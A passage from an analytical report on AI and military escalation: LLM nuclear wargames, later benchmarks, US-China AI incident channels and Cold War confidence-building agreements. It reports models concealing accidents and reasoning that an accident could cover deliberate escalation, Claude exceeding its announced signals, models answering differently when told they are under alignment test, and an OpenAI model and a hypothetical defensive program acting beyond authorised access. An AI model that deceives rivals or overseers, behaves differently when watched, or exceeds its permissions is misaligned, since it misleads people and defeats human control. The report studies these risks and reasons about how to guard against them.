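| Threat to the regime's survival | 20 turns | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | 950–1,000 |

The other two models changed much less. Claude's median peak stayed at about 850, and Gemini's average action was almost the same with and without a deadline.

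These deadlines are a poor substitute for real time pressure, because Payne counted them in turns and the models did not have to think faster as a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 was responding to the approaching end of the game. A player who is losing on the last turn gains nothing by waiting. This is closer to the position of a government about to lose a war than to that of a cabinet with ten minutes to interpret a message.

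The deadline scenarios also described more desperate situations than the open-ended ones. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another included the line "all options must be considered." The race for minerals is a better test because neither side faced destruction. GPT-5.2 still escalated further there than in most of the open-ended games, which suggests that the deadline itself had some effect. But that comparison includes only two games with a deadline, and Payne acknowledges he could not fully separate the deadlines from the stories around them. Newer models have also replaced all three models he tested.

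### Threats and restraint in Payne's games

Payne looked at 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them. The rival de-escalated on its next move after 25 percent of them. It de-escalated about as often after explicit conditional threats (77 of 285, or 27 percent).

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the models. Rivals usually kept going after these threats, but the paper doesn't report how often they de-escalated after conventional moves. Without that rate, we can't tell whether nuclear threats made de-escalation more likely than conventional moves did (if the rate was 10 percent, for example) or less likely (if it was 40 percent).

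The models sometimes backed off, but they never gave anything up. They chose none of the eight actions scored below zero, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender and included stopping the fighting and proposing a ceasefire. They did return their forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, in about 7 percent of their actions, which would be a considerable act of restraint in a real crisis.

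The scoring may explain part of this. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne tied winning to aggression in the game. A side that conceded would normally lose territory unless its rival conceded at least as much in the same turn, and the two sides could not arrange that in advance. A real government might gain from a concession, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey. But the rules did not force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side did more than say it was considering nuclear weapons.

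GPT-5.2's restraint did not usefully reassure the other models. They learned that they could safely escalate against it, and did so in the open-ended games. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's record of not following through and had predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint gave Gemini little indication of what it would do when it was about to lose.

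Claude's signals had a similar weakness. Its actions matched them 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Kydd's theory would predict this, since keeping one's word requires little sacrifice when little is at stake. A rival that judged Claude's honesty by its early moves would have trusted its signals in the middle range, when Claude usually went beyond them.

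### Hidden accidents

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that action with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. The simulation disclosed the accident only to the side that had it. The rival saw the more severe action, with no indication that it was accidental.

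Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The simulation prompted the models to consider telling the rival about an accident, and they could have done so in a public statement, but none did. In several games, Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances. But the game encouraged it, because each model saw a record of its rival's recent signals and actions that marked any large gap between the two as an escalation beyond the signal, whether it came from an accident or a lie. The worst gaps also stayed in memory longer than other moves.

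Suspicion was also fairly reasonable. Accidents affected about 7 percent of all actions, while Claude went well beyond its signals in about 18 percent of its own, so a rival that assumed Claude had escalated on purpose would often have been right. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, because a model that had escalated deliberately could have made the same claim, and neither side had any evidence to offer. In 1967, by contrast, the Soviet navy could check Johnson's statement about where the American carriers were.

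Payne's games could not show whether a rival would believe an explanation that it could partly verify, because no model ever offered one.

### The 95 percent figure

News coverage of the study focused on one figure, 95 percent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in that share of the games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same figure for nuclear signals and threats.

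Payne writes in one part of the paper that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, and in another that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use. In both cases, that means 20 of the 21 games. *Shall we play a game*, a second article from King's College London, also calls nuclear use "near-universal."

The figure for signaling is more reliable than the figure for nuclear use. Payne counted any action numbered 450 or higher as nuclear use, but actions 850 and 950 are threats against cities. By his account, a side made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The average also doesn't show a large difference within one model. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

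The LessWrong post points out that the same games could have supported the opposite headline. In more than 95 percent of them, no model chose to attack cities with nuclear weapons. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

### The same model in other tests

Some later studies found that models favored using nuclear weapons much less often, and others found that they did so much more often. The largest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also worked on the CSIS games. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state on whether to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force,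 or threaten or use nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in a different order, and got the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the answer might change. The models also recommended nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent).

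Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in what looked like a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose rival could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions did not include anything about civilians or morality. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs with an English prompt but only 17 percent with a Japanese one. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in every language.

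GPT-5.2 also took part in the other two studies, so it is possible to compare how the same model behaved in each.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Lead a fictional state over many turns | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
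| Touchent | Make one move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and Payne's count includes some threats. Even so, they differ far too much to reflect a fixed tendency. They depend heavily on what the researchers told the model about winning, retaliation and the number of turns left. Claims from these studies that "AI uses nuclear weapons in 95 percent of crises" or that AI is cautious therefore apply only to the particular game that produced each result.

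In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the London defense institute RUSI, Leo Keay also argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer little insight into how a real war would escalate. His own simulations include a war over Taiwan in 2030, and he gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and results from human wargames. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it usually remained limited. Giving the model more realistic material is an improvement, but it also steers the model toward what strategists already believe. The essay doesn't name the model or give the numbers behind its findings, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are.

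Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, varying the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average answer was about 21. It fell to about 7 when Chupilkin added a sentence saying that the model was undergoing a test of its alignment with human values, and every model's average went down. A model might therefore look more peaceful in a safety test than when a ministry uses it. It could also look more warlike in a simulation than in real use, if it treats an obvious game as fiction.

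These results don't show what a government would do with a model's advice. The West Point results suggest that officers may often keep their own opinion, and a cabinet would compare the software's proposal with those of its generals and diplomats. The simulations are more useful as a warning to anyone building decision-support systems, because the same software may recommend patience or a nuclear threat depending on how someone describes the crisis.

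### An experiment on speed alone

No study described here gave people a working hotline, a deliberate pause or a way to reassure a rival, and then varied only the speed of events. Lin-Greenberg's wargames varied whether a lost aircraft had a crew, and Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys varied whether a machine controlled a nuclear threat. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has no option for sending a private signal, consulting an ally or asking for more information, the steps a worried government would probably take first.

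A game could test the effect of speed directly. Two teams of officials would play A and B, starting when the malfunctioning drone sinks a patrol boat. A would send B an explanation that takes 40 minutes to receive and check. B's missiles would be ready after 30 minutes in half the games and after two hours in the other half. If B's teams held fire much more often when preparation took two hours, that would be good evidence that speed matters by itself. Further games could require an hour's pause before any strike, to see whether the pause gave the explanation time to work or only gave A time to prepare an attack.

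Such an experiment would require many more games than the two CSIS ran. If B's teams struck in 60 percent of the faster games and 40 percent of the slower ones, researchers would need about 95 games in each group, or 190 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Language models could be used for a cheaper first version of the experiment. Payne could run one scenario many times, delivering each signal before the rival's move in half the games and after it in the other half. A side that had an accident could send its rival evidence of it. Officials would still have to play some of the same games, because a frightened cabinet may not respond to an explanation the way a model does.

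## Channels for reporting AI incidents between governments

None of the language models in Payne's games sent its rival a message about an accident, even though the simulation prompted them to consider it. Governments could send such messages through an *AI incident channel*, a link for telling each other about a serious malfunction, misuse or unexplained act of an AI system. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up, but they have published little about how it will work.

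### What Washington and Beijing agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks in New York on 20 September. American officials there proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of national security incidents involving AI, according to Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two men and described it as part of the existing trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own summary. The table compares the two summaries, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

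| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the United States and China had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text does not use the term. If it is only a new name for AI, the difference is harmless. If officials later take it to mean the most advanced models, a simple program that steers a drone might not count, even though it could easily cause an accident at sea.

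It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Bessent's examples of major risks were runaway AI agents and non-state attackers, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Neither Bessent nor He runs a military. Economic officials could still use the channel to report a drone accident, but their own armed forces would first have to tell them about it.

### The exchange due in November

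It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

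Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for closer communication about AI safety but doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as planned for that month.

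The two presidents exchanged views on AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have called this the promised session or announced another by early December. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The uncertainty matters because the negotiators had left the details for November. They had run short of time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. They still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. EconoTimes notes that public statements also do not name the people who would staff the channel or explain what a government should do when it receives an alert.

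### Which incidents count

The United States and China would have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents, and they may disagree about who decides whether an incident meets it. According to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), China does not want the United States to decide alone what counts as a serious threat.

If the threshold for reporting is too low, duty officers will soon treat every report as routine, even one that explains why a radar has gone offline. Huxiu cites a British research group that recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Most such cases have nothing to do with the other country.

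Thresholds based on harm have a different weakness in that they exclude near misses. According to Huxiu, CNN reported on 18 September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Because nobody boarded the ship, a rule limited to actual harm would not have required a report. Extending the rule to near misses would have relied on the United States to volunteer an embarrassing mistake that China had no way of noticing.

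Huxiu points out that Bessent and He met two days after CNN's story, though neither government has connected the two. Officials probably began planning the vice premier's visit before CNN published, so the story may have affected the agenda but is unlikely to have caused the meeting.

Some incidents begin inside companies. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model entered a Chinese military network in the same way, Chinese analysts might trace the intrusion to the United States before the American government knew about it. Washington could not explain the incident through the channel until the company reported it.

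According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A workable rule might require a report whenever an AI system has affected the other country's military or essential services without permission, even if it caused no damage. This rule would cover the imagined intrusion into a Chinese network but not most of July's 306 cases. It would also leave out the cargo ship case unless the two governments added a separate rule for military operations begun because of an AI error.

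### A confidence-building measure

Lonergan argues that the channel is best judged as a *confidence-building measure*, a usually voluntary step that reduces the risk of misreading without limiting arsenals. The agreement would be worthless as arms control because it does not restrict either country's AI, change the balance of power between them or include any means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan would judge it by whether it makes the rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate, which could reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation.

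This is a fair standard, and it explains how two governments competing fiercely over AI could agree at all, since neither has to give up anything it wants to build. But it is also easy to appear to meet, because announcing a channel takes almost no effort. LaRoche's objection still applies to a voluntary arrangement, since an officer must recognize an incident before choosing to report it. Better evidence of success would be a named office on each side, regular test messages and, eventually, a report that one government sent when it could have kept quiet.

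### Four proposed designs

Ruhl's 2024 proposal for an AI hotline between the US and China covers civilian and military systems. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating money and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and it calls Washington for help.

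Ruhl would model rules for reporting AI incidents on the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. It required each government to report any nuclear accident of its own that could create a risk of nuclear war, and to tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. An AI agreement could include the second duty, so that a government whose radar failed would ask about the failure before concluding that the other side had caused it.

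*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by Godek and Elmgren from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, puts more weight on regular meetings. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information on risks, write notification procedures and review incidents afterward. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, while existing defense channels would deal with military AI in the physical world.

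Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. China still cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The talks are also slow. Officers did not hold a special meeting about the Hainan collision of April 2001 until that September. The meeting was useful for preventing another collision but came far too late to calm the crisis.

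The military hotline that Tianjiao Jiang proposed in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University would also carry reports of operations still under investigation. This is valuable because it lets a commander report an incident before knowing what caused it.

CATALINK, a project of the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, is a broader system for preventing or containing conflict of any kind. It would link the leaders of several countries through simple terminals and a network that would keep working if the internet failed. The designers want to use open-source hardware and software so that each government can inspect the equipment instead of having to trust a rival's product. The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 separate lines to connect every pair, but a single shared network could connect them all.

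| Design | Who is connected | What they report | How the recipient knows the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents hotline | The two governments, perhaps on existing lines | Civilian and military AI incidents | Not specified, though existing lines have their own safeguards |
| Standing dialogue | Officials, technical staff and companies, with defense channels for weapons | Risks, incidents and reviews | Presumably settled in the notification procedures |
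| Military hotline | The two armed forces | Accidental, unauthorized or unexplained operations | Depends on the line they use |
| CATALINK | Leaders of several states | Any message in a crisis | Encrypted terminals that users can inspect |
| September 2026 channel | Not public | "Incidents", without a public definition | Not public |

The United States and China already have telephone lines between their presidents and between their militaries, so a third line would add less than an agreed list of incidents. Godek and Elmgren's dialogue is the only one of the four designed mainly to produce such a list. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the institute behind CATALINK, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise urge the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need it. CATALINK would be most useful if a war had damaged the ordinary lines or an incident involved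 a third country.

### A defensive program goes too far

An example with states A and B shows what an incident report would have to do. Both are nervous about a disputed island, and A uses an AI program to protect its naval supply network. A's officers have allowed the program to block intruders but not to act on machines outside the network.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | B's intelligence service scans A's network for weaknesses, as it does most nights. |
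| 02:01 | A's program blocks the scan, traces it to a server in B, logs in with a password it found in B's scanning tool and shuts the server down. |
| 02:02 | Screens at B's coastal radar stations go blank, because the same server carries their data. |
| 02:10 | B's duty officers report a probable attack, and B's missile batteries go on alert. |
| 02:25 | A's technicians discover what the program did and cut it off from outside networks. |
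| 02:40 | A's duty officer sends B a first report. |

B's officers have good reason to be alarmed. Blinding the radar would be a sensible first step in an attack on B's port, and the officers do not know that their own intelligence service was using the server. B's leaders will meet at 3 a.m. to decide whether to strike A's naval base.

If the two governments had adopted the second duty from the 1971 agreement, B would have asked A about the radar at 02:10. A's technicians could then have started looking for the cause 15 minutes before they found it in this example.

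### What the first report should contain

B's leaders need to receive, within 20 minutes, facts that they can compare with their own records. An apology would not help them much.

| Subject | A's report | How B could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One of our defensive programs shut down your server at 02:01 | The server's logs |
| Authority | No officer approved this, and we are investigating the cause | Hardly at all |
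| Containment | We cut the program off from outside networks at 02:25 | Whether intrusions stop |
| Repair | This command will restart the server | A test on an isolated copy |
| Forces | None of our ships or aircraft is moving toward you | Other radars and satellites |
| Next contact | The same officer will write again at 03:10 | Whether the message arrives |

The report also needs proof of who sent it. A's terminal can add a digital signature, a code that it calculates from the text with a secret key. B checks the signature with a matching key that A provided in advance, and the check fails if anyone has altered the text. A time and serial number let B detect a genuine report that an attacker has recorded and sent again during a later attack. A valid signature shows that the report came from someone with access to A's key, but the report could still be false.

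A should word the line about authority most carefully. No officer approved the login to B's server, but officers did approve the program and let it act on its own, so B may reasonably hold A responsible. A would do better to state which limit the program broke than just to call the incident "unauthorized". A should also avoid guessing at the cause. It may have a log of every command without knowing why the program chose it, and if A blames a software fault at 02:40 and a hacker at 03:10, B will suspect that both explanations are false.

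A also has to decide whether to mention B's scan, since the program's behavior looks unprovoked without it. Mentioning the scan may sound like an accusation, but it could be how B's leaders first learn that their own service played a part in the incident.

### Why B might not believe it

If government A attacked government B's radar on purpose, it could send the same accident report as if it had hit the radar by mistake. Suppose B's officers put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent before the report arrives. Suppose also that A would report a real accident 90 percent of the time and would falsely report an attack as an accident 60 percent of the time, since the message takes only a few minutes to write. The report would then lower B's estimate only to 22 percent.

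Repairing the damage is more persuasive. If A's command restores the radar within minutes, A loses whatever advantage an attack would have given it. An attacker might restore it only 5 percent of the time. If an honest A would still do so 90 percent of the time, the estimated probability that A is attacking falls to about 2 percent. As with Kydd's concessions, the step persuades B because an aggressor would be reluctant to take it.

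Silence is more suspicious once a channel exists. With the first set of numbers, B's estimate would rise from 30 to 63 percent if no report came. An honest government that waited until morning to finish investigating could therefore make matters worse, so it has good reason to send a short first report and correct it later.

### False reports of accidents

Governments have lied about incidents before. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, the United States announced that a weather research aircraft had probably strayed off course because its pilot had trouble with his oxygen supply. On 7 May, Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive and recovered parts of his equipment. A summit in Paris collapsed later that month.

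The most obvious use of a false report is to gain time. If state A had blinded state B's radar on purpose, it could announce an investigation, promise an answer by a set time and move its ships in the meantime. A could also stage small accidents over several months to learn how quickly B detects an intrusion and which forces it puts on alert. B's questions about each incident would also show A what B's sensors had recorded.

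B might look for patterns in A's reports. If A's systems have averaged two serious accidents a year, and accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in a given month is less than one in a thousand. But AI accidents may well not be independent, because a faulty update could cause the same mistake on dozens of machines in one night. A burst of reports could therefore be honest.

A safer policy for B is to delay its retaliation when it receives a report, but stay on alert. B could switch on backup radars and move ships out of port while it postponed the strike on A's base. This removes much of the benefit of lying, since A would still face an alert opponent. B would need to tell A what it was doing, because A could mistake ships leaving port for preparations to attack.

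The two governments could also agree that whoever reports an accident will switch off similar systems for a day or two. This would hinder an attacker that needed those systems for the next stage of its plan. But it would also tempt B to provoke A's defensive programs into overreacting and then insist that A turn them off. A criminal group that wanted to rob both countries could do the same. If the agreement required A to switch off only the programs' ability to act outside its own network, A's defenses would keep running.

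### Unanswered reports and exposed weaknesses

Even a well-written report is useless if the other government doesn't read it, and China has ignored or delayed answering American calls in earlier crises. Ruhl accepts this and argues that it makes routine use of the channel more important. Staff who exchange test messages every day and discuss minor incidents every month would at least know that the equipment worked and whom to contact. The evidence that routine use helps is mixed. Weekly calls between Indian and Pakistani officers did not keep Pakistan from rebuffing India in May 2025, but the two countries later used the same line to arrange the ceasefire.

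Technical contacts below the leadership level could help more. In the example, an engineer in B could confirm within ten minutes that the server's logs matched A's report, before B's leaders met at three. The engineer could do this without accepting A's explanation or promising anything on B's behalf. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese officers would hesitate to do even this on their own authority, so their leaders would have to approve a short list of tasks in advance.

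Some officials will object that reports reveal weaknesses. A has to tell B that A's program can break its limits and that it reached a server B considered secure. An enemy could use the first fact to attack A's program, and disclosing the second would close off a way in for A's own spies. A can limit the damage by describing the program's effects but not how it works. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder them. A can leave out only so much, because the details that would help an enemy are often the ones needed to convince B.

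Secrecy may also be worth less than officials think. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing abroad until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, the Soviet Union and other governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of such accidents. When B's radar screens go blank, B likewise already knows that something has happened, so A gives away less by explaining it. The chatbot's error about the cargo ship left nothing for China to detect, and it would probably never have been reported through a voluntary channel.

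Writing in Caixin, Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. In the example, A's report reached B 39 minutes after the program shut down the server. A technical block on logging in to outside machines would have prevented the incident and kept B's radar on.

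## Rules agreed before a crisis

Many encounters between automated systems will end long before an incident report like A's could arrive. Rivals won't need some explanations if they have already agreed on what an act means.

Suppose A's patrol drones come within 20 kilometers of B's coast on 30 percent of peaceful flights, and would do so in 90 percent of attacks. If B thinks 1 percent of flights are attacks, it will see a drone this close on nearly a third of flights, and should put the chance that the drone is attacking at about 3 percent. Now suppose A and B agree to keep their drones outside the 20-kilometer line, so that a peaceful drone crosses it only by malfunction, on 1 percent of flights. B will then see a drone inside the line on only about 2 percent of flights, but when it does, it should put the chance of an attack at 48 percent.

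The rule prevents most alarms but makes the remaining ones more serious, so A and B also need to agree on what happens after a violation. They might agree that B can shoot down any drone that crosses the line and that A will not retaliate. Then neither government has to find out within a minute whether the drone crossed because of a malfunction.

### Accidents and missile launches

The 1971 accidents agreement, whose reporting duties Ruhl wants to copy for AI, also required each government to announce in advance any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*). A radar crew that saw the missile would then already be expecting it. In unexplained nuclear incidents, each side also had to act in a way that made the other less likely to misread it, but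 the agreement did not specify how.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers began work on 1 April 1988 and carried notifications of missile launches (Reagan Library, 1988). Their staff also make human contact every two hours to test the line, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). With tests this frequent, a broken link or an unstaffed desk should be noticed quickly.

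The Federation of American Scientists counted 1,800 messages in 1988, when the centers served two agreements, and 15,000 in 1997, when they served 20. The average per agreement fell from 900 to 750, so the growth came from new agreements. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centers have proved their worth but concede that their contribution is hard to measure. When a launch alarms nobody, there is little evidence that it would have caused a crisis without the centers.

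### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea in the 1960s. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States proposed talks that year, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

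*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the main rules of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships had to stay clear of each other's formations, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities and report collisions through the other's naval attaché. Ships also had to signal what they were doing. The navies developed short codes for this, which a captain could read without an interpreter or a call to his capital. For example, "IR 1" meant that a ship was carrying out oceanographic work.

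The Soviet Union wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of good conduct. The negotiators left distances to a committee, and the question was still open 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. The article suggests that fixed distances may now make sense because crews can easily measure them with radar and GPS. The case is stronger for drones, because A's and B's might each follow a reasonable interpretation of "well clear" and still disagree about which had broken the rule. However, an aggressive commander could send his drones right up to the minimum distance.

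Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations. In April 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet crews of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A legal adviser replied that the review was the place to seek redress, and the Americans went to Moscow for it (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

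The reviews changed behavior on both sides. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped." American pilots also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. The meetings stayed out of the press, which made it easier to admit fault. According to a later U.S. Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral acknowledged at one meeting that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

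### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo, citing the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because if incidents were independent, a yearly count averaging 100 would usually vary by only about 10 in either direction.

But the fleets may have met less often. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and the war there had been one reason for the earlier encounters. If encounters fell by 30 percent, for example, incidents per encounter fell by 43 percent rather than 60. Relations were also improving, and the two governments signed nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit. New international rules for preventing collisions took effect only in 1977, too late to explain the early drop.

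Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Middle East war, yet Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. In the 1980s relations were much worse and American strategy brought the fleets into closer contact, but crews on both sides still behaved correctly with few exceptions, according to the dissertation *Cold War at sea*. Neither better relations nor fewer encounters can explain that conduct. The agreement probably deserves much of the credit, especially since Lehman could name specific practices that stopped after a review.

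In *Beyond Competition*, however, Zhang argues that each government wanted to reduce incidents in a way that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation." In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The Soviet captains knew what the Americans were doing and wanted to stop it, and a rule that prevents misunderstanding cannot settle a dispute over where ships may sail.

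The same limit has affected similar rules between the United States and China. In 2014, the two countries added a more detailed memorandum to their 1998 maritime agreement. Both also use a set of naval signals that 21 Pacific navies reaffirmed that year, but dangerous encounters have continued. The later U.S. Naval Institute article attributes this partly to Chinese orders to be more aggressive, citing the American admiral Samuel Paparo, and partly to a disagreement over what counts as international waters. Pedrozo opposed a Soviet-style agreement with China, partly because most of the harassment came from fishing boats and civilian agencies, which a treaty between navies would not bind.

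### Rules for autonomous systems

The 1972 agreement does not cover uncrewed aircraft and ships. The Russian fighter that collided with an American drone in 2023 also dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it, which would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew, according to *Uncrewed but Confident* in War on the Rocks. The simplest fix would be to extend the existing rules to uncrewed craft.

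In a proposal published by the Washington research institute CNAS (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described a broader *autonomous incidents agreement*. It would set rules for encounters between autonomous systems, provide for sharing information about deployments in disputed areas, and let officers consult about incidents, possibly by hotline. The rules should cover a system's behavior, which a rival can observe, and not its programming.

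One of their suggestions is a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires at them. If both sides followed it, neither would intentionally start an exchange. They would have to agree on what counts as firing. In the earlier example, A's drone jammed B's radar and B's battery treated this as an attack. Sensor errors could also still start an exchange. If B's sensors wrongly report a shot in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the two sides' systems meet 50 times a day, B will fire first about once every 200 days.

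Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are ones a country would harm itself by breaking. An army that kills prisoners, for example, encourages its enemies to fight to the death. They contrast the rule against killing prisoners with the old rules for attacking merchant ships, which required submarines to surface and expose themselves. Governments abandoned those rules in the First World War because the advantage of ignoring them was too great.

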